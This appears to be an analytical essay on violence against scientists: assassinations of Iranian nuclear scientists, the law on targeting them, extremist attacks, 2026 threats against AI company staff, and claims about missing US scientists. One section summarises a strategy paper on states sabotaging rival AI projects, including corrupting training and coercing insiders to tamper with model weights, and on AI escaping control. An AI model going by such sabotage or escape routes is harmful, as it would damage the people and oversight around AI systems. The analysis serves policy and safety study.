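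Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, was designing a gun for Iraq with a barrel about 150 metres long. In March 1990 a gunman killed him outside his flat in Brussels. The case is unsolved. Iraq never finished the gun, which depended on one man far more than any nuclear programme does. But British customs officers seized sections of the barrel a few weeks after his death, and the seizure alone might have stopped the project.

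Tobey (2012) argues in *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets* that a state tries to kill another country's nuclear scientists out of desperation, when it believes its survival is at stake and sees no military or diplomatic alternative.

### Iran from 2010 to 2020

Between 2010 and 2012 attackers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in Tehran, usually while the scientists were travelling by car. In 2020 attackers used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom many consider the architect of Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Israel did not claim responsibility for any of these attacks.

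The number of deaths is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six before June 2025, while Jordan and Whitlark count ten since 2007. The counts probably differ because some of the deaths may have had other causes. Iranian reports, for example, attributed a physicist's death in 2007 to gas poisoning.

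The nuclear physicist Fereydoun Abbasi survived a car bomb in 2010. The next year Iran put him in charge of its atomic energy agency. He later said on Iranian television that the country could make nuclear weapons and that he would work on them if asked. The attempt on his life evidently did not deter him, and his government did not consider him too exposed to promote.

### The strikes of June 2025

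On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day war against Iran and openly made nuclear scientists one of its targets. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the war Israeli analysts listed Iran's 100 most important nuclear scientists and cut the list to about a dozen. They reportedly ranked the scientists by their knowledge of weapons and by how hard they would be to replace (roughly V and r in the model of target selection). They then compiled a file on each man's work, movements and home.

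Israel later named eleven men it had targeted, whose average age was 60, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. All eleven had worked for SPND, a research organisation in Iran's defence ministry, and at least nine had belonged to the weapons programme that Iran scaled back in 2003. An Israeli commander who helped plan the attacks said in Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) that knowledge is "the core asset of any weaponization program".

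The first Israeli weapons hit apartment blocks and houses in Tehran at about 3:21 a.m. Earlier attackers had mostly targeted scientists on the road, and the scientists targeted this time reportedly thought they were safe at home. Israel struck many homes at almost the same time, so the others had no chance to hide after the first strike.

Events outside the scientists' own work mostly explain why Israel acted when it did. Over the previous two years, Israel had badly weakened Iran's allies in Gaza and Lebanon and destroyed some of Iran's air defences, and the Syrian government, another Iranian ally, had fallen. An Israeli general told Mekhennet and colleagues that there was finally an "operational opportunity". In terms of the model, the chance of success had risen and the expected damage from retaliation had fallen. A researcher can therefore become much less safe because of events unrelated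 to her research.

Many people died because they lived near a target. One strike killed Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a theoretical physicist, in his sixth-floor flat in a building known as the Professors Complex. It also killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. A microbiologist who lived three floors below lost his daughter, son-in-law and grandson. He told Frontline that he knew Tehranchi as a physicist and the head of a university. The microbiologist's relative said they had not known Tehranchi was important to the government.

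On the first night of the war, Israel struck the home of another scientist, Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber. He was out, but the strike killed his 17-year-old son. He later went to a relative's house about 200 miles away for the mourning ceremony. On the last day of the war, Israel killed him there, along with 15 civilians, four of them minors. Reporters from the Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five strikes on scientists. Israeli officials say they did everything possible to limit the harm.

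The Institute for Science and International Security reports that during the war Israel also used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists, whom it had not attacked, that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. It offered rewards and safety to informants. Someone invited to join a secret project would then have to fear both an air strike and colleagues who might be informants.

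### Why the counts of the dead differ

The day after its first strikes on Iran, Israel's military announced that it had killed nine senior scientists and experts (IDF, 2025). Its later list has eleven names. Israel's ambassador to France told the Associated Press that Israel had killed at least 14, as reported in Avaz's *Izraelci su ubili najmanje 14 naučnika iz iranskog nuklearnog programa*. The Institute for Science and International Security found 19 names by adding reports in Iranian media.

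| Source | Deaths | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| IDF, 14 June | 9 | Scientists killed in the opening strikes |
| IDF, later list | 11 | Senior weapons scientists killed during the whole war |
| Israel's ambassador, in Avaz | At least 14 | Nuclear experts, without a full list of names |
| Institute for Science and International Security | 19 | The IDF's 11 and eight others named in Iranian media |

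The institute found no evidence that any of the other eight had worked for SPND or the earlier weapons programme. One was a chemical engineer married to a man on Israel's list. Another was a young AI researcher who died after an explosion in the building opposite his home. Accounts differ on whether a third was an AI specialist or a professor of international relations. The total of 19 therefore counts scientists who reportedly died in the war, while the list of 11 is a better guide to whom a state chooses to kill.

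### The killings of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader in the first hour, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). The two sides announced a deal to halt the war on 15 June.

According to DefenseMirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026), Prime Minister Netanyahu said on 12 March that Israeli strikes had killed a senior nuclear scientist, and on 24 March that they had killed two more. He did not name them in the quoted remarks. On 28 March, air strikes on the western city of Borujerd killed Ali Fouladvand, the head of research at SPND, and members of his family. According to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026), he had survived an attack in June 2025 in which his wife died. Iranian media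 called him "an ordinary citizen".

If Netanyahu's figures are right, at least four nuclear scientists died in March alone, even though Iran had moved most of the survivors of the first campaign to safe houses.

### How much killing scientists delays a programme

The Institute for Science and International Security thinks Iran will find it hard to replace the scientists it lost in June 2025. It argues mainly that Iran's leaders feared leaks, so probably only a few people had tacit knowledge of the latest work and of how all the parts fitted together. If so, this secrecy made them harder to replace. The institute also expects threats against scientists to discourage recruits. Israel also destroyed laboratories, equipment and a copy of the programme's archive, so successors have fewer documents to learn from.

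Some of the institute's own evidence suggests otherwise. The archive records meetings in 2003 at which Tehranchi and a colleague urged the group to document its past work and keep its best staff. Iran may have other copies of those documents. Ten of the eleven men on Israel's list also held university posts, and some had spent decades training students. The institute describes this training as a way to produce recruits for secret work.

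Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on nuclear proliferation, told the Associated Press that Iran had replacements one rank down. Avaz reported that Fitzpatrick thought the replacements were less qualified but would eventually complete the work. If bomb designers take as long to train in Iran as they did in America, promoting an experienced deputy would save years.

How much skill Iran needs depends on the weapon. Mekhennet and colleagues report that from 2023 the CIA gathered intelligence that Iranian researchers were studying a crude device, which would take about six months to build from the uranium Iran already had. Iran could not have tested it beforehand or put it on a missile. Killing an expert on compact warheads would do little to prevent Iran from building such a device.

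Iranian officials disagree about how much damage the killings did. The head of the atomic energy agency told Frontline that the deaths had "zero impact" because the men were university lecturers. The president of the university that lost five of them said it would take time to restore what they had provided. The university president's statement is more credible because he had good reason to play down the loss.

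Jordan and Whitlark think killing scientists may delay a programme but is unlikely to destroy it. Iran, for example, may have thousands of other nuclear experts. Governments can also turn dead scientists into martyrs, win public support and redouble their efforts. In 2012, Tobey had also expected modest delays at best, and warned that killings could provoke retaliation, make a diplomatic solution less likely and make international inspectors' work harder.

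Thousands of people attended funerals for the scientists and military commanders Israel killed in June 2025, and posters in Tehran celebrated the scientists. Iran barred inspectors from key sites and expanded a secretive underground complex. But Israel and the United States had also bombed Iran's main nuclear facilities, and the bombing would probably have caused much of the same reaction even if no scientists had been killed.

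For the same reason, nobody can say how much of the delay came from the killings. American, Israeli and UN officials think the attacks as a whole set Iran back by years, but the loss of enrichment plants may account for most of that. Past cases do not settle the question either, because states tend to attack the programmes that frighten them most, and a programme that continues after its scientists die might have advanced faster had they lived. Still, none of the cases above shows that killings alone ended a nuclear programme, and Israel evidently thought its first campaign had left enough experts to justify another campaign within nine months.

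### Whether a scientist is a lawful target

The law is fairly clear in peacetime. Hays Parks, a lawyer for the US Army, set it out in the Department of the Army's *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989). A country's citizens, whether private or public figures, are entitled to immunity from deliberate violence by another state's agents. Killing one of them for political purposes is assassination, which international law forbids. Parks makes an exception for self-defence against an immediate or continuing threat, but his examples are mostly bandits and terrorists. That exception would be hard to apply to an engineer in a Paris hotel.

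In war, the *principle of distinction* allows armies to attack combatants but not civilians. A scientist who belongs to the armed forces is a combatant. According to the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015), an enemy may attack combatants even when they are asleep or queuing for a meal. A civilian scientist loses protection from attack only by taking a *direct part in hostilities*.

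No treaty defines that phrase. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed three conditions in 2009, all of which an act must meet:

1. It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or property.
2. It causes that harm directly, which the ICRC takes to mean in a single step.
3. Its specific purpose is to help one side in the war and harm the other.

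The dispute about nuclear scientists is mainly over the second condition. The ICRC normally treats weapons research, like work in a munitions factory, as part of the general war effort, because someone still has to build the weapon and decide to use it. But according to a footnote in its guidance, some experts had doubts about extreme cases in which a civilian's expertise might decide a war. Their example was the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War.

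Parks would have allowed attacks on such people. As a rule of thumb, he suggested asking whether a government exempts a civilian from military service because the person's work is worth more to the war than their service would be. By that standard, the civilians who made up more than 90 per cent of the American bomb project were legitimate targets. He acknowledged that experts disagreed on how much participation makes a civilian a combatant, and his memorandum states that it is not official policy.

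Israel's legal case, published in *JUSTICE* (2026), seems designed to fit the ICRC's footnote. It describes some of the dead as military scientists and the others as civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. It argues that the civilians had exceptional and necessary expertise and were using it so that Iran could deploy nuclear weapons against Israel, with a pivotal effect on the war.

Legal scholars are divided. Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) that the attacks on nuclear scientists seem unlawful. At an ICRC expert meeting on the question, several participants insisted that nuclear weapons experts had been protected since the Second World War, however valuable they were. Zwanenburg adds that one scientist today arguably matters less than Oppenheimer did. Aaron Dumont and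 Kai Budelmann go further in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025) and call any deliberate attack on these civilians a war crime.

Michael Schmitt, who took part in the ICRC's meetings, leans towards thinking the attacks were lawful, though he says he lacks the facts to be sure. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), he argues that the test should be how critical a person's work is to the use of force. He thinks soldiers will stop respecting the law if they see it protecting people who are essential to the fighting. A broader definition also gives civilians a reason to stay away from the war.

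That incentive works only for people who can leave. Schmitt and the ICRC agree that a scientist forced by a government to build a weapon is still taking part, because they judge participation by the purpose of the work, regardless of her wishes. A government that bans a weapons scientist from travelling may therefore trap her in a job that, on Schmitt's view, makes her a lawful target. Schmitt and the ICRC would both protect a scientist who does not know what her work is for.

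The legal case for targeting a scientist depends heavily on how close the programme is to producing a weapon. Schmitt asks how advanced the programme is and how much the individual contributes to it. According to Mekhennet and colleagues, neither the CIA nor Mossad believed that Iran had begun to build a bomb, which makes it harder to argue that the scientists were directly causing harm. Israeli analysts replied, in effect, that they might not notice in time if Iran started. That risk is a reason to fear the programme, but it does little to show that the scientists' work met the ICRC's second condition.

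The people in the neighbouring flats are civilians under any interpretation of the law. An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules are not reliable protection for a scientist, however. Tobey expects a state that fears for its existence to override legal and ethical objections.

### Sabotage between AI rivals

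States may come to fear a rival's AI project as they now fear a nuclear programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that they will, and that they will sabotage any project that might give a rival overwhelming power or escape human control. It calls the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

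Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying on AI developers, then moves to covert sabotage, such as degrading a model during training, and then to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants. The last two steps are physical attacks on the same sites, which they think are probably unnecessary, and then wider hostilities.

The escalation ladder described by Hendrycks and colleagues includes using staff to gain access to AI projects, but not killing researchers. A state might extort an insider into tampering with a model's weights or training data, break into employees' devices, or collect information on what a company's scientists are working on. If they are right, sabotage between AI powers would expose researchers mainly to coercion and spying. But the top of the ladder includes threats against things unrelated to AI, and a state prepared to go that far might also harm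 people.

A state has good reasons to prefer machines to researchers as targets. A large data centre is visible from space and takes a long time to replace, while many AI researchers have colleagues who could continue their work. The attackers in the cases above also had less reason to fear retaliation. They were already at war or faced a much weaker opponent, and none of the countries whose programmes they attacked had nuclear weapons. An intelligence service that killed engineers in California or Beijing would risk war with a nuclear power to delay a project by perhaps a few months.

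The legal case for attacking AI researchers is also weaker, since most work on commercial products. Schmitt says research makes a scientist a lawful target only if its purpose is to produce or use a weapon, not if it merely turns out to be useful for one. Improving a general chatbot would therefore not make someone a lawful target, even if an army later bought the chatbot, but adapting a model to choose targets during a war might.

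The legal position of Ana, the hypothetical mathematician, could change quickly. She is a civilian while she works on encryption for a company. If her home government stopped her at the airport, went to war and made her decipher the enemy's military messages, she would be gathering intelligence, which Schmitt counts as direct participation in hostilities even under duress.

A government could make AI researchers more attractive targets by bringing them together. Some American advisers have proposed a state project to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues envision a desert compound of leading researchers, and warn that satellites could easily find it and that rivals might attack it pre-emptively. The researchers there would work for a state in one known place, possibly on a weapon, and would lose much of the practical and legal protection that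 private employment now gives them.

No public evidence shows that a state has killed anyone for their work on AI. The AI researcher who died after the explosion opposite his home in June 2025 may not have been a target. In June 2026 another Iranian AI researcher, Ali Ehsanian, died in Nice. Iran's state broadcaster Press TV blamed Mossad and a strategy of "scientific decapitation" (Ben Ari, 2026, *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'*). The circumstances of his death were not yet public at the time.

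## Violence and threats by individuals and extremist groups

A state that attacks a scientist usually wants to slow a programme, so it considers what she knows and who could replace her. Someone with a grudge who looks for a researcher's address usually wants to punish someone or frighten others, so he may target her simply because the public associates her with AI.

In the model of target selection, V is then the publicity or satisfaction that the attacker expects, which depends on the victim's role and fame. Teaching her method to colleagues does not protect Ana from this attacker. Being less famous than her chief executive does not protect her either if the chief executive has bodyguards and Ana walks home alone.

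A few extremists want the materials or facilities that researchers can access. *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry* (De Cauwer, Barten and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Islamist cell behind the 2015 Paris attacks shadowed a senior director of a Belgian nuclear research site, probably to prepare a kidnapping. It is unknown whether the cell hoped to steal radioactive material or to bomb the site.

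### Kaczynski and later campaigns

Between 1978 and 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who wanted to bring down industrial society, posted or planted 16 bombs in the United States, killing three people and injuring 23. His targets included engineers, computer scientists and a geneticist, but the three people he killed were a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and a timber industry lobbyist. Kaczynski had addressed the parcel that killed the lobbyist to the man's predecessor. Another bomb injured a university secretary who opened a professor's post.

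Kaczynski belonged to no group and had no personal link to most of his victims, which made him very hard to find. The FBI arrested him in 1996 only because his brother recognised his ideas and style in an essay that newspapers had published.

Animal-rights extremists targeted researchers for their laboratory work. In 1990, a bomb under a scientist's car in Bristol injured a baby in a passing pushchair. In 2006, activists left a firebomb meant for a University of California, Los Angeles researcher on the wrong doorstep, but it failed to go off. Two years later, firebombs in Santa Cruz hit a biologist's home and a colleague's car on the same morning, and the biologist's family had to climb out of an upstairs window.

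None of these attacks killed anyone, but intimidation sometimes worked. One UCLA neuroscientist gave up his research on monkeys in 2006 after activists harassed him and his family. Another became more outspoken after attackers burned his car in 2009, and helped organise a public rally in defence of animal research.

In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two academics at a university near Mexico City. A group that opposed nanotechnology claimed the attack and cited Kaczynski with approval. He had been in prison for 15 years by then, so his influence had come through his writing and fame, not through an organisation. In May 2012 two anarchists shot and wounded the head of the Italian company Ansaldo Nucleare in the leg outside his home in Genoa. A court convicted both men the following year.

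### Fifty years of attacks on the nuclear industry

The nuclear industry has had determined opponents for decades, so its record helps show how often such opposition turns violent. De Cauwer and colleagues searched a database of more than 200,000 terrorist attacks and found 91 against nuclear targets from 1970 to 2020, fewer than one in 2,000. The attacks took place in 25 countries, killed 19 people and injured 117. Sixty of the injuries came from one violent protest against a planned waste dump in South Korea in 2003.

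Only 12 of the 91 incidents were attacks on scientists or engineers. Anti-nuclear extremists carried out more attacks than any other type of group, but they mostly targeted installations and building sites. De Cauwer and colleagues found that separatists and jihadists caused the most deaths.

The clearest example is the campaign by ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, against a nuclear power station at Lemóniz in northern Spain. ETA kidnapped and killed the chief engineer in 1981 and killed the project's director in 1982. Work stopped, and the station never opened. The killings were not the only cause, since a large peaceful movement had also fought the plant and a new government soon froze much of Spain's nuclear construction. Still, the killings show that violence can stop a project even when other engineers have the same skills, because those engineers may refuse to come to work. Frazier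 fears that an attack on a few AI experts could have this effect.

The total of 91 incidents has several limitations. The database is meant to exclude attacks by states, but it includes four incidents in Iran, some of which may be the killings of nuclear scientists widely attributed to Israel. Seven of the incidents were attacks by one man in Japan on a railway company that he thought used too much electricity. The records for 1993 have been lost. The database also covers only violence and immediate threats of violence, so it excludes most of the hostile messages that scientists receive.

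### How many scientists receive threats

In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed scientists who had spoken to the media or posted on social media about COVID-19. It found most of them through science media centres, which put journalists in touch with experts. Of the 321 who replied, about 15 per cent said they had received death threats afterwards and 22 per cent reported threats of physical or sexual violence. Six people, about 2 per cent, said someone had physically attacked them.

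These scientists had all chosen to speak in public about an unusually bitter subject, and those who had received threats had more reason to respond to the survey. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the share of all scientists, or even of all COVID-19 researchers, who receive death threats. The survey also did not establish how many of the senders meant what they wrote.

In 2022, the journal *Science* sent a survey to 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19, whether or not they had given interviews. Of the 510 who replied, 38 per cent reported at least one kind of attack, from insults to death threats. If none of the others had been attacked, the share among everyone contacted would be only 2 per cent. The true share is probably well above that, but the survey can't show by how much.

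Researchers who appear in the media more often seem to receive more abuse. In 2023 the campaign group Global Witness published a survey of 468 climate scientists, of whom 39 per cent reported online harassment or abuse. Among those who appeared in the media at least once a month, the figure was 73 per cent. The sample was self-selected, but a bias that affects both groups equally would not explain the gap. A researcher who agrees to a television interview can expect some abuse, though very little of it leads to an attack.

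### The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a gate and hurt nobody. Police later arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he had tried to break the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building and kill anyone inside.

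Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. They say the list named chief executives, board members and investors. If that description is complete, he had picked out the people who lead and fund AI companies and left out the researchers who understand the models best. But anyone in the building that night could have been a victim, including a cleaner or a guard.

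Federal prosecutors have charged him with attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm. California has charged him with eight offences, including two counts of attempted murder. The state charges carry a possible sentence of 19 years to life, according to HNGN's *Man Charged With Attempted Arson and Murder After Throwing Incendiary Device* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May.

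A judge refused to release him before trial. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that the prosecutor told the court the suspect had planned for weeks and driven from Texas with a gun and ammunition. His lawyers said he had no criminal record and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. One of them had earlier called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

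In July, a judge in the state case set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defendant's diagnosis could make him eligible for treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers were not requesting this at the time. His lawyers say he was suffering from acute psychosis on the night of the attack.

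Hours after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small child. He hoped it would dissuade the next attacker, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). The photograph might make some people think of him as a father, but it also shows strangers what his family looks like, and nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger.

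Two days later, someone fired a shot from a car near the house, and police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun. OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with Altman and that nothing suggested anyone was targeting his home, according to Fox News' *Two arrested possible shooting near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026). The shooting therefore does not belong in a count of attacks on AI companies, although some early reports treated it as a second attack.

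An attack four days before the firebombing also falls within this subject, if it is defined broadly. Someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres (Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026)). The councillor had no part in developing AI, but he had a vote on where data centres were built, and his neighbours knew where he lived.

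### Threats against staff

The Wall Street Journal examined police records of threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. On 15 April, five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby. He showed a guard an envelope marked with an executive's name, told him the executive was "going to be killed" and said he needed to warn someone. The guard could not know whether the man was delivering a threat, passing on a real warning or suffering from a delusion. The man left without violence, and the police did not arrest him.

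That incident and four others at Anthropic, which happened around the same time or later, appear to have had different causes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* mentions the August case, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* describes the most recent one.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Apparent grievance | Outcome |
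|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | A man entered the lobby and said someone would kill an executive | Unknown | No arrest |
| April | A rejected or would-be employee threatened to mutilate employees' children | He believed the company had stolen his work | No arrest; he said he did not want to hurt anyone |
| June | A customer in Oklahoma threatened to come to the office with a gun | He could not reach a person to ask for a refund | Anthropic reported him to the police |
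| 14 August | A user of the chatbot Claude threatened the chief executive and said he had bought a rifle | Unknown | Anthropic told the police; no arrest or charge |
| 24 November | A man in South Korea told Claude that he would blow up the headquarters | Claude's answers had frustrated him | Police searched his home on 2 December and found no explosives; he said he had been joking |

None of the five cases led to violence. Some of these men may never have intended any, but an employee who reads a threat against her children can't know that. The threat to employees' children applied to administrators' children as much as to executives'.

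The last two cases became known because the men typed their threats into the company's own product. A similar remark to a friend or in a diary would probably never have reached the police. As AI companies get better at detecting threats in chatbot conversations, the number of known threats will rise even if people are no angrier.

Liferaft, a company that searches social media and other sites for threats against large corporations, told The Wall Street Journal that online threats against AI executives and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026. They fell somewhat in June. Liferaft sells this monitoring, so it benefits when companies are worried. The figure has no published starting number, so the rise could have been from 10 threats to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000. It also combines threats against people with threats against buildings.

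A real increase is still likely. The firebombing happened during this period and probably prompted both imitation and angry talk, and police recorded cases of people going beyond posting. But most people who write hostile messages do nothing further, and someone planning an attack may keep quiet, so a sevenfold rise in messages does not mean that an attack became seven times as likely.

### Three domains of grievance

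Terrorism researchers have sorted the grievances that AI creates into three domains. The first is the *economic order*, which covers lost jobs, the concentration of wealth in a few companies, and the electricity and water that data centres use. The second is *state and institutional power*. People may be angry that governments fail to regulate AI, or that they use it for surveillance and war, and some fear that it will destroy civilisation while officials do nothing. The third is the *social and personal fabric*, which includes loneliness, the loss of an identity built on skilled work, and direct harm, such as when a chatbot encourages a relative's delusion.

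An *accountability gap* links the three. When an algorithm turns down a claim for benefits, the programmer has never heard of the claimant and the official did not make the decision. The claimant has been harmed but can't find anyone who chose to do it. The theory is that some people in this position will look for a substitute and settle on whoever most visibly represents the technology, such as an executive, a researcher or a councillor who approved a data centre. AI also changes faster than courts and regulators can respond, which strengthens the belief that complaining is useless.

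The 2026 cases fit this quite well. The Indianapolis shooting belongs to the first domain, and the firebombing belongs to the second if prosecutors are right about the motive. The Oklahoma customer's threat is almost a textbook case of the accountability gap, since he made it after failing to reach a person.

However, the domains are so broad that it is hard to think of an attack they would not fit. Hundreds of millions of people worry about their jobs or distrust the government's handling of AI, but only a handful have turned to violence. The framework's defenders accept this and describe grievance as necessary for violence but not sufficient. Nobody has tested the framework against a full set of cases. A security team could use it to identify which colleagues might attract anger, but not to judge from a person's opinions whether they are dangerous.

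It also draws attention to insiders. An employee whose job AI has taken over could turn on the company, and so could an AI researcher who has come to think his own work is monstrous. Either would already have a badge and know where people sit. No known attack on an AI company has followed this pattern.

### Do warnings of extinction feed violence?

Investigators recovered online writings in which the Texan suspect warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Many AI researchers and campaigners give similar warnings, and the attack started a dispute about whether they share the blame.

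Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Dawn that talk of existential risk radicalises "the most vulnerable individuals" and had radicalised the suspect. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the language of those who want to pause or stop AI was out of control and had always had the potential to cause violence. Someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone may come to see an attack on them as self-defence.

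Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that the attack was condemned by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks. PauseAI said that the suspect had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as ambiguous. A co-founder of another group, Stop AI, told Dawn that the suspect had asked on its forum whether he could discuss violence. The moderators replied that this would get him banned, and he never came back.

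Both groups have an interest in distancing themselves from him, but their accounts are specific, and nobody has produced evidence that either encouraged him. Good moderation kept talk of violence off Stop AI's forum, but the young man who wanted to talk about it went elsewhere. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, objects to calling such attackers lone wolves, because they take part in online communities even when they act alone.

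Psychosis might explain why the suspect turned violent, and warnings about AI might explain why he chose Altman. Without the warnings, he might have attacked someone else or no one, and a single case is not enough to tell which.

Weiss-Blatt's explanation does not fit most of the other incidents well. Their known motives concerned a data centre, a refund, stolen work and an annoying chatbot, not extinction, so those threats would remain even if campaigners stopped mentioning extinction. People other than campaigners also give these warnings. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

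It would also be strange to ask people to keep quiet about a danger they sincerely believe in because a very few listeners might react violently. If the danger is real, the public needs to know about it. Altman, quoted in SFist's *Young man who came from Texas to allegedly kill Sam Altman* (2026), wrote that much of the criticism of his industry comes from sincere concern and is "quite valid", but he also asked everyone to tone down their language.

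His distinction seems right. Campaigners can describe a risk in full without calling named people murderers or discussing where they live. They can also explain why violence would not achieve the attacker's aims. If an AI company's chief executive were killed, a deputy could take over, rival companies would carry on, and the public would probably turn against the cause. That argument may not persuade someone during a psychotic episode, but it could persuade a frightened person who is still deciding what to do.

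Companies face a similar choice in how they treat their critics. A guard needs to know about a man who has threatened to bring a gun, but tracking anti-AI activists in general could convince peaceful opponents that nobody will listen to them. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic is preparing to do such general tracking.

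## How likely harm is, and why researchers misjudge it

A researcher can't judge her risk from the news, because journalists rarely write about the thousands of her colleagues who retire unharmed. She needs a *base rate*, which is how often an event happens in a comparable population without any special cause. In 2026 many Americans, including the president, wondered whether someone was killing the country's scientists. Base rates answer most of that question, though less clearly than some sceptics suggested.

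### The missing scientists of 2026

In February 2026 a retired Air Force general walked out of his home in Albuquerque and did not come back. He had commanded the Air Force's research laboratory and had some contact with people who campaign for the release of UFO files. People online soon linked his disappearance to other cases and claimed that the victims were all scientists who knew nuclear or space secrets.

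By April, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee and a colleague had written to the FBI, NASA and two government departments to ask for briefings on the claim. The committee's *Comer & Burlison Seek Information on Missing Nuclear and Rocket Scientists* says they were acting on "unconfirmed public reporting" that at least ten people had died or vanished, which might be a grave threat to national security if accurate. The FBI then announced that it would lead a search for connections between the cases.

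*Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists* (Tuquero, 2026) covered 14 people named in these claims. Several were not scientists, and there was no evidence for one post's claim that nearly all of them had worked together. Most of the cases now have an ordinary explanation.

| Person | What happened | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicist who founded an anti-gravity company | Died in 2021, in her late seventies | Alzheimer's disease |
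| Founder of an institute for "exotic science" | Died in June 2022 | Self-inflicted gunshot, according to news reports |
| Asteroid scientist, formerly at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) | Died in July 2023, aged 59 | Heart disease |
| Air Force veteran who was due to testify about UFOs | Died in 2024 | Alcohol and drugs |
| JPL engineer who worked on Earth science missions | Died in July 2024, aged 61 | No public cause |
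| Former construction foreman at Los Alamos | Walked out of his home in May 2025, aged 78 | Missing; no sign of foul play |
| JPL specialist in rocket materials | Disappeared on a hike in June 2025 | Missing; probably got lost |
| Administrative assistant at Los Alamos | Disappeared in June 2025; a hiker found her body in May 2026 | Gunshot wound; unclear who fired |
| NASA electrical engineer | Died in a burning car in July 2025 | Road accident |
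| Property custodian at a nuclear weapons plant | Left home on foot with a handgun in August 2025 | Missing |
| Cancer drug researcher at Novartis | Disappeared in December 2025; searchers recovered his body from a lake in March | No foul play suspected; both his parents had recently died |
| Fusion physicist at MIT | A gunman killed him in December 2025 | The killer was a former classmate who had just shot students at Brown University |
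| Astrophysicist at Caltech | A gunman killed him at home in February 2026 | Police arrested a man who apparently did not know him |
| Retired Air Force general | Left home with a revolver in February 2026 | Missing; no evidence of foul play |

Some of the explanations were available before the theory spread. Believers found it suspicious that the asteroid scientist's family had not announced a cause of death, but the county coroner had recorded heart disease, according to *The UAP “Body Count” Doesn’t Add Up* by West, a science writer who investigates UFO claims. West also found that two months before the astrophysicist was killed, police had arrested the suspected killer for trespassing on the same property with a rifle. In late April federal investigators concluded that the MIT physicist's killer had acted alone, probably because he was dissatisfied with his own life.

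Four people were still missing in August, and the assistant's death remained unexplained. Her body had decomposed too far for the medical examiner to establish whether she shot herself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inconclusive autopsy adds to mystery of Los Alamos lab worker found dead* (2026). Her family does not believe she did, and said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Lab worker who vanished last year found dead in New Mexico* (2026) that the hiker found her in an area people had already searched. But her niece had told reporters that the assistant had no high-level security clearance and that nothing linked her to the other cases. Even if someone murdered her, that would be weak evidence of a campaign against scientists.

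The general was still missing in the autumn. Sözcü's *Trump'ın UFO kararı sonrası kayboldu* reports that his wife told police she did not suspect foul play, and that dispatchers' records suggested he had planned not to be found. He had retired more than 12 years earlier, and she thought it unlikely that anyone would abduct him for such old secrets. In the model of target selection, V had fallen considerably since he retired.

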